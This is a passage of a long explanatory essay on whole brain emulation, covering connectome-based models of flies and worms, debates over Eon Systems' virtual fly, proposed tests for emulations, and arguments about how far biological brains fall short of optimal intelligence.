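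Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only ten sensible choices for each next word, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible openings after 80 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, an hour of sensible conversation is good evidence that something more than a list produced it. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it could converse sensibly without being intelligent, then intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

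An emulation meets this stricter requirement. By definition it runs the same internal causal processes as the original brain, so if an engineer's brain processes information in the right way, her emulation does too. It also does not work like a list of conversations. The simple state vector described earlier is about a petabyte, and the emulation uses the same synapses in every conversation.

Brain simulations sometimes use lookup tables too. To save time, programmers may calculate in advance how an ion channel responds to each voltage, so that the program can look up the answer. But such a table contains no replies to questions, and the emulation still has to produce those through the interaction of billions of neurons. Tables could in theory replace larger and larger pieces, first single neurons, then small circuits, then whole regions, until only Block's machine was left. It is hard to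 say where in this series intelligence would disappear, but the tables would become impossibly large long before the end.

So the first premise can be amended to require the right kind of processing, and an emulation satisfies it with or without that change. Some philosophers would ask for more. John Searle, for example, used his Chinese room to argue that no program understands anything merely by running, but his argument belongs with those about consciousness.

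### Learning, unfamiliar problems and the body

The second premise can look true by definition, because a defender can always say that a model lacking one of the original's abilities wasn't detailed enough. To test the premise, someone has to choose a level of detail in advance, build a model at that level and check whether it has the original's abilities.

Learning is the ability modellers most often leave out. A copy with fixed synapses could still solve a puzzle it was given, but without lasting learning it would have only part of intelligence as defined in the first premise.

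Unfamiliar situations are a harder test than familiar ones. A woman can usually learn a new card game in an evening, and an accurate copy of her would learn it by the same processes, even though nobody had recorded her playing it. This works only if the copied laws hold outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

The need for a body is a more serious qualification. Brunton, Abe and colleagues argue in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that animal intelligence comes from the nervous system and the body acting on each other, not from abstract computation in the brain alone. Evidence from flies supports this view. A team led by labs at Harvard and Princeton mapped every connection in the fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the map suggests that local circuits near the relevant body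 part often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. A copy of a fly's brain without the nerve cord would therefore lack many of the fly's abilities.

Humans depend less on such circuits for the abilities people usually call intelligence. Someone whose spinal cord is severed at the neck can no longer walk, but she can still do algebra, argue and learn Spanish. So although an emulation of an adult brain needs some kind of body, it probably does not need an exact copy of the body's mechanics. An emulation of a newborn's brain would need much more, because babies learn about the world largely by moving around in it.

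Speed also matters if "as intelligent" includes finishing tasks in time. An accurate emulation that ran as slowly as the Fudan group's model could eventually prove a theorem, but it could not hold a conversation with anyone outside its simulated world.

### Whether it would be artificial intelligence

An emulation would be artificial intelligence if the term means any intelligent system that people have built, since engineers would have written its code and it would run on a computer. Under a narrower definition that covers only systems whose abilities come from design or from training on data, it would not be, because its abilities would come from a brain shaped by evolution and individual development.

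*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, distinguishes AI agents from brain emulations by what counts as success. An AI agent succeeds in a maze if it gets through efficiently, by whatever method. An emulation of a mouse succeeds if its internal activity matches the mouse's, so it should get lost if the mouse would have.

The copy's abilities are the same under both definitions, so no experiment could show which is correct. Actual models also mix the approaches, taking their wiring from an animal and other parameters from machine learning. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people want emulation as a route to AI with a brain-like architecture, which they hope would be easier to align with human values.

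### Why the worm has not been emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. It has 302 neurons, which Brunton and colleagues divide into 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 interneurons that link the others. Forty years after the first wiring diagram, biologists have about ten complete diagrams, covering both sexes and five stages of development.

Randi and colleagues' measurements showed that the worm's wiring diagram alone does not predict its activity well, partly because the diagram leaves out neuropeptides. Each neuron's response to its input is also especially hard to guess in the worm, because most worm neurons don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller needs to know how each cell turns input into output over its whole range.

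Zanichelli and colleagues describe partial simulations that join the worm's neurons to a model of its body and surroundings and reproduce some basic behaviours. To build more complete models, researchers have proposed extending experiments like Randi's until they know how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs.

### Two models of the fly's brain

The fly's wiring has been a better guide to what its circuits do than the worm's, even though the fly's brain is much larger. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, taken from an electron-microscope map of one adult female's brain.

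They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell, like neuron B in the earlier example. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the only number they were free to adjust. Software had predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. In their equations, one spike through a single synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so around 160 synapses have to act together to raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 7 millivolts needed to reach its threshold.

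The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates some of them. Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate one type of neuron at a time. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 types tested would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too.

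That is 95% correct, but the figure overstates how well the model predicts. Only 14 of the 106 types had the effect, so always guessing "no" would have scored 87%. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy across 164 predictions, and 84% when this experiment is excluded.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding but would not stop a fly from taking strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, one group of sensory neurons makes 78 synapses directly onto a key cell, so counting direct connections alone would probably have led to the wrong prediction. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would fail to activate the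 cell strongly.

The model's mistakes also make sense. It did badly with some inhibitory neurons because inhibition has no effect in a network that is silent to begin with. It was also wrong about one type of neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to model part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They kept the wiring fixed and let 734 other numbers vary, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity.

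Because different settings might solve the task equally well, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with published measurements from 26 studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which anyone had measured it. They also picked out the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

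Neither the wiring nor the training alone was enough to predict the cells' activity well. With real wiring but random settings, the model predicted which cells prefer light or dark but did poorly on direction of movement. When Lappalainen and colleagues trained it with only the broad pattern of connections between cell types, it predicted activity badly. Even with both real wiring and training, some of the 50 versions got a well-known motion detector backwards, so that it responded to downward instead of upward movement. Those versions had an average error of 5.316 on the task, compared with 5.297 for the versions that got it right, so they would have been hard to tell apart by performance alone.

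Neither model demonstrates much intelligence. One covers reflex-like feeding and cleaning, the other covers the early stages of vision, and their synapses never change. The visual model isn't a copy of any individual fly, since the team assembled its wiring from several partial maps and repeated the pattern across the eye. Success in flies may also carry over poorly to mammals. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines much of what a circuit does, whereas much of what a circuit does in the mammalian cortex comes from learning.

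### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Lights flicker beside it in the shape of a fly's brain. According to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We’ve uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

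The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing model of the fly's body with 87 joints, inside a program that simulates physics. The system repeats four steps:

1. Something happens to the virtual body. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust settles on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
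2. The program calculates how the brain model responds.
3. It reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns this into simple commands. Two types of neuron control steering, one controls forward speed, another starts cleaning, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

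Researchers had already trained the controllers to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated movements of six legs, and Eon's system includes none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the whole brain model could be replaced by a script that tells the fly to clean if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a similar-looking demonstration that used no connectome.

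The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the body model can hide mistakes in the brain model. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a tidy step. The surroundings were also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment.

Eon concedes most of this in its account. It compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It says its staff chose the links between neurons and movements partly by hand, and that the flickering visual activity is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects behaviour. The model mostly leaves out hunger, hormones and learning. It also uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce everything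 a fly does.

Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended calling it an upload by saying that uploading comes in degrees, but on that view Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body.

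The brain model controlled when the fly fed or cleaned itself, and the earlier experiments give some reason to think that it did so through roughly the right circuits. The video provides no further evidence of this, since the script would also produce a fly that eats when it touches sugar.

### Replacing the real wiring

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues released a virtual animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, matching them at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding the network when the body moved like a real fly.

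The result walks very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The worm's wiring supplies a rich pattern of activity, and the trained network learns to turn that pattern into steps. Brunton and colleagues say that randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well. They call their creation a "digital sphinx" and built it because they consider it scientifically meaningless.

The sphinx doesn't exactly reproduce Eon's method. The Transmitter says that Eon used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to join its parts, whereas Eon describes choosing links by hand and training controllers by imitation. But for both systems, realistic movement is not evidence that the brain model is accurate if another part of the system can produce it.

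Researchers can check for this by running the system with the real wiring, with scrambled wiring, and with a simple script in place of the brain. If the fly finds the banana equally well each time, the real wiring contributed nothing that the test could detect. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that comparing a connectome with a randomly connected network is an important control for this kind of work.

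The scrambled network should have the same number of neurons, range of connection strengths and balance of excitation and inhibition as the original. Otherwise it may fall silent or fire uncontrollably, and its failure would show little. Any part that was trained with the real wiring must get the same amount of training with the scrambled version, since a decoder fitted to one network will do badly with another. The task must also be too hard for a short script.

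Shiu and colleagues had already run a control of this kind on their brain model. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100. This is good evidence that the measured wiring matters for feeding. The evidence would be stronger if they had readjusted their one free constant for each shuffled network, because they chose its value using the real wiring.

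Eon has published no such comparison for the embodied fly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body model this way might make it walk, and that without more detail nobody can tell whether Eon's version is more accurate than a random one.

### Flies that play computer games

In September 2026, Janelia and Google released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can in principle follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs, instead of passing it to a ready-made walking program.

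Programmers immediately used the map to play computer games. One of them, Alex Wormuth, connected it to the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts neural activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which is meant to help the network learn. Gizmodo also described another demonstration, in which Super Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

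Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded that most of those he could check do not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. One demonstration uses *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator said that it was overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others. The demonstration also makes little use of its visual input. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which either put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or use machine learning to change the connectome's own numbers.

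The *Beat Saber* demonstration fails the test of unfamiliar situations because it cannot play a new song. Its success on the old song is closer to Block's list than to a fly's behaviour. However, a real fly presumably could not play *Beat Saber*, so it is unclear what an accurate emulation should do. A better test would use something flies are good at, such as following a smell through moving air.

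### A body connected muscle by muscle

Janelia had already made a realistic virtual fly that could walk, fly and steer by sight. Its controller was an artificial network that had learned to imitate real flies. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* quotes the project's leader, Roman Vaxenburg, calling this network "a little brain", though none of its wiring came from a fly.

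A newer model replaces much of that artificial brain with mapped neurons. Mason McGill, who also worked on the 2024 visual model, presented it at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026. China Science Daily (2026) reported that his team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals.

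They then used machine learning to work out how the system might behave. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies making the same movement. Activating those model neurons while the fly walked straight made it turn.

This is much better evidence than a realistic walk. The team compared activity inside the model with activity inside real flies, and changing that activity had the expected effect. The team also used anatomy to determine which neuron controls which muscle, a kind of connection the digital sphinx lacked. Helen Yang of Oregon Health & Science University, who helped to map the fly's nervous system, called the approach very promising. Once the team releases the model, other groups can scramble the nerve cord's wiring, repeat the training, and see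 whether the resemblance to real flies disappears.

### Criteria and tests for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose seven scales for deciding whether a model is detailed enough to count as a minimal brain emulation. The table shows both ends of each scale and roughly where Shiu and colleagues' fly model falls.

| Criterion | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Fly model of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
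| Wiring | Random or invented | Complete and checked | Measured in one fly |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | About the whole body | Just over 90% of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Full, with growth and pruning of connections | None |
| Model of each neuron | A unit that does not spike | Several compartments | One spiking compartment |
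| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Resolution in time | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

The model does well on wiring and on the number of neurons, but it has no plasticity or neuromodulation. Adding Eon's virtual body changes none of these entries. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of several animals on ten features. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

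Separate scales measure how complex a model's behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it reproduces, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and whether the model can learn over seconds, days or years. The first premise of the argument is about learning and coping with unfamiliar situations, so these scales are more relevant to intelligence than the ones in the table.

There are no agreed tests for brain emulations yet. Carboncopies Foundation, which is preparing a public "Brain Emulation Challenge", wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity in the living animal, during a task and at rest. For a fly, it suggests checking whether the neurons that act as an internal compass behave as they do in real flies, and whether the model moves between internal states as real flies do. To count as an upload, the model would also have to contain the memories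 or synaptic strengths of one particular fly.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants the model's 100,000 or more neurons to fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as those of a living fly. It is reasonable to expect a match only to within the fly's own variability. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests that interfere with the system. If silencing a certain neuron stops a real fly from turning left, silencing the same neuron in the model should have the same effect. A model that only imitates recorded activity will often fail such tests.

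A system could fail all of these tests and still be intelligent, just as a chess program can play very well without resembling a grandmaster's brain. The tests matter because the argument for emulated intelligence assumes a faithful copy, which would let people infer abilities that nobody has tested directly. Without a faithful copy, they would have to test each ability separately, as they would with any other computer program.

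Learning would make a good first test of intelligence in an emulated fly. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that is repeatedly paired with a mild electric shock, then gradually forget over the following hours or days. When tested with a smell that nobody used while building it, an emulation should learn after about as many shocks and forget at about the same rate. A version with scrambled wiring should do clearly worse, even if its connections to the body were trained just as much. Shiu and colleagues' model could not pass this test because its synapses never change.

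## Whether biological brains fall far short of optimal intelligence

An emulation that passed every such test would be only as intelligent as the animal it copied. Some people hope for much more because they think a living body keeps its brain far below the best possible intelligence. Whether they are right depends on what "best possible" means. It could mean the best any agent could do, or the best a machine with the brain's energy, size and speed could do.

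### A perfect agent without limits

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula for an agent's score, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon):

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)*

The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
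- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each thing the agent might observe next and of each reward it might receive. The agent and the environment take turns.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
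- *Σ* adds up the results for every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes her guess. Υ adds up performance over infinitely many such games, so specialists like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would score very low.

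Legg and Hutter call the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. At every turn, it considers all the environments that fit what it has seen, works out every possible future in each, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can program it, because to be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever and no general method can tell which. Even if someone supplied all the values of *K*, there would be far too many futures to work through. With two possible actions per turn, there are about 10³⁰ ways to act over 100 turns, before counting the environment's possible responses.

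Every brain and every possible computer falls short of AIXI, so we learn little about biology in particular from the comparison. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score, but they suspect people might not do much better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

The scale is also open to dispute. *K* depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the formula's reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which is the formula's basis for giving simple environments extra weight.

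### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took the machine into account in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in the same surroundings. In symbols, the best program is

*argmaxₗ V(l, M, E)*,

which means the program *l*, out of all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest expected success *V* in the environments *E*. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), where they ask whether a way of thinking makes the best use of limited time and mental effort.

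On this definition, a habit that looks careless can be optimal. Suppose a woman scores a point each time she picks the riper of two apples. One look takes a second and is right 70% of the time, and fetching the next pair takes four seconds. With one look per pair, she scores 0.7 points every five seconds, or 0.14 per second. If she takes three independent looks and goes with the majority, she is right 78% of the time but needs seven seconds, so her score drops to 0.11 per second and she should look only once. But if each look took a thousandth of a second, she should take about forty, and she would score nearly 0.25 per second.

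Legg and Hutter think that resource limits have no place in a definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but finding out how much the body holds the brain back requires comparing machines with different resources. A brain could be close to the best possible for its size and its 20 watts of power, and still be far below what a larger machine with more power could do.

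### The case for a large shortfall

Three works argue that biological brains fall far short of optimal intelligence: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) and Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012).

Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 spikes per second, while a processor runs ten million times faster, at about two billion cycles per second. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. These ratios exaggerate the brain's disadvantage, because a neuron combines input from thousands of synapses before it spikes, whereas a transistor only switches on or off. But the slowness of neurons still limits how many steps a brain can take one after another, and a person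 who recognises a face in half a second has time for perhaps a hundred.

The body also limits the brain's size and energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Signal speed would allow a much larger brain. Bostrom calculates that signals could cross a brain of 0.11 cubic metres, more than eighty times the volume of ours, and return within 10 milliseconds.

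People can also keep very little in mind at once. Bostrom puts the capacity of working memory, which holds what someone is currently thinking about, at four or five items. People have a related limit when identifying one item from a fixed set, such as one of several musical tones. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that capacities measured this way averaged about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six alternatives apart.

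Sotala emphasises what software can do that brains cannot. A surgeon spends ten years learning her job, and her knowledge is lost when she dies. A program with the same skill could be running on a thousand machines the next day, and its makers could inspect and change any part of it.

Evolution gives little reason to expect brains to be optimally intelligent. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces slightly better than its competitors, and it can only modify existing designs. It also could not have selected for skill at algebra or programming. Bostrom suggests that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors began one soon after they became able to.

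A great mathematician's brain uses about as much power and space as anyone else's, so most brains must perform well below what their hardware allows, at least in mathematics. Perhaps exceptional ability brings weaknesses elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it must.

Computers multiply long numbers billions of times faster than people do and beat the best players at chess and Go, which proves that human brains are not optimal for those tasks. Their better performance proves less about how well brains learn. By one estimate, the Go program AlphaZero reached the level of a human champion after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years, though it examined far more possible future positions per move than a person does.

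### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour is very slow by another measure. They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, and express the result in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

A fast typist copying English text types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which makes ten bits per second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text. The same method gives similar results for record performances in which the person only looks and remembers:

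| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |

The figure of ten bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister themselves list 39 bits per second for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes the limit as less than 50.

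Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Each light-sensitive cell used for colour vision can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about two bits per spike, transmits roughly as much information as the whole person.

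Zheng and Meister answer several objections. One concerns an artist who drew a detailed city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he had placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10 bits per building, or 10,000 bits in total, which is only about 4 bits per second of flight. Another objection is that people feel they take in a whole scene at a glance, but eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, as anyone can check by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the words around it.

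The most important criticism is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepts the argument for conscious tasks and memories. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) likewise explains the number as the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task, which leaves out any movement that doesn't change the outcome. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was uneasy about how freely it was applied outside engineering.

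More importantly for the question of optimal intelligence, a rate of ten bits per second doesn't show that brains think badly, because it measures how much a choice specifies, not how much work went into making it. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and picks one of 30 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or less than 0.02 bits per second. A perfect player who took as long would produce no more, and a computer printing random digits would have a rate billions of times higher than either.

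People can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit on conscious thought. That may be true of implants in a living brain, but an emulation could run faster than the original. Its rate per second of real time would then rise, even though it would still have one thought at a time.

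### Energy-efficient signals and short wiring

Neurons may fire slowly because spikes use a lot of energy. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996), William Levy and Robert Baxter asked which firing rate conveys the most information for the energy spent. Divide time into short slots, in each of which a neuron either spikes, with probability *p*, or stays silent. Each slot can carry up to

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

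bits of information. This is highest, at one bit, when the neuron spikes in half the slots. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a spike costs 100 units of energy and a silent slot costs 1. Spiking half the time then costs about 50 units per bit. A neuron that spikes in only 3% of slots carries 0.19 bits per slot at a cost of about 4 units, or about 20 units per bit. It sends information more slowly but gets two and a half times as much from the same energy.

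Real neurons do seem to be short of energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for perhaps fewer than 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once.

The brain's layout is economical too. The worm *C. elegans* has 11 clusters of neurons, which could be arranged in about 40 million orders. In 1994 Christopher Cherniak reported that the worm's actual order needs the shortest total length of connections. But Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag (2006) moved individual neurons around in a computer model and found arrangements with 48% less wiring. For the areas of the macaque cortex, they found a saving of 32%. By this measure, brains are within a factor of two of the optimum. They also found that some of the extra wiring is useful, because long connections let signals reach their destination in fewer steps, an advantage that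 a network with only the shortest possible connections would lose.

### Cannell's argument from physics

Jacob Cannell makes a much broader claim in *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the brain is about as good as any conventional learning machine could be if it had to run on 10 watts (his figure for the brain), stay cool at about the brain's size, and learn from about ten billion moments of experience.

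Most of Cannell's case rests on the energy needed to move information. Brains and computer chips both consist mostly of wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes a minimum amount of energy. The total for all the brain's axons and dendrites is about 1 watt, not far below what the brain uses. He gets a similar figure for the synapses. In his view, the brain therefore could not save much energy, and it is slow because running faster takes more energy. A machine of the same design running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

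Cannell also thinks that the brain's circuits are close to optimal, because people can recognise complicated images in as little as a tenth of a second, enough time for only a dozen or so steps between brain areas. This speed doesn't prove that no other circuit could do better with the same number of steps. He limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers.

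*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* summarises serious objections to Cannell's physics from a prize contest for the best arguments about his essay. Steven Byrnes rejected the idea that a wire copies a bit from tile to tile, because the voltage on a short enough wire rises everywhere at almost the same time. The bit isn't copied along the way, so the minimum energy for copying doesn't apply.

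Another winner, who writes as spxtr, calculated the loss in 100 metres of an ordinary type of coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), far below Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules. The contest's organiser, who had started very sympathetic to Cannell, concluded that the tile model is probably invalid but that many of his points about design trade-offs are sensible.

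The cable shows that Cannell's bound is not a law of physics, but not that a brain's wiring could use much less energy, because such a cable is a couple of centimetres thick and billions of them would not fit in a skull.

The brain's hardware could be efficient even if its algorithms are poor. A commenter on Cannell's original post argued that the first priority is finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. Measurements of energy and wiring cannot show how good the brain's algorithms are, and no one has proved a limit on how well a machine with the brain's resources could reason. The evidence from coding and wiring therefore makes it less likely that the brain's hardware falls far short of what its energy and size allow, but it does not settle how far people fall short in skills that evolution never selected for.

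### How much energy physics would allow the brain to save

Both sides of this argument appeal to the minimum energy of computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, about 7 to 70 million times the minimum. Yudkowsky used a similar calculation to argue that physics would permit a brain no smaller or colder than ours to run a million times faster, living through a subjective year every 31 seconds.

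The room for improvement is much smaller than these numbers suggest, partly because Landauer's minimum applies to a computer that works extremely slowly and makes many errors. The chance that heat flips a bit falls roughly as *e^(−E/kT)*, where *E* is the energy protecting the bit. Limiting errors to one in a trillion takes about 28 *kT*, or forty times Landauer's minimum.

A synaptic event also does more than erase one bit. It changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which is closer to multiplying two numbers. Physical noise makes this operation imprecise unless many charged particles take part, and each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many. Cannell estimates that 8 bits take about 100,000 particles at roughly 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules in total. By that estimate, the brain uses only about 12 to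 125 times the minimum energy.

But his estimate is very sensitive to the precision. Measurements from the hippocampus suggest that synapses hold about 5 bits each. At that precision, an operation would need 1/64 as many particles, and the brain would use roughly 800 to 8,000 times the minimum energy. Some of the 20 watts also goes to keeping cells alive and sending spikes down axons, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the synapses. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could use less than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built one that could do a brain's work.

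The energy calculation does not imply that a mind with a million times the computing power would be nearly a million times as intelligent. In language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that prediction error falls roughly as computing power raised to the power −0.05. On that trend, a million times more computing would only halve the error. Brains may follow a different curve, however, and a small drop in error can bring a large gain in ability.

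### What an emulation would shed and what it would inherit

An emulation copies the brain's organisation, so it has the limits that come from that organisation, though not those that come from the body.

| Limit | In a living brain | In an emulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Set by neurons and axons | Set by the computer |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Whatever its operators can supply |
| Copying | Impossible | As easy as copying a very large file |
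| Editing | Learning, drugs or surgery | Any stored number can change |
| Working memory | A few items | The same few items |
| Biases and habits of thought | Present | Present |
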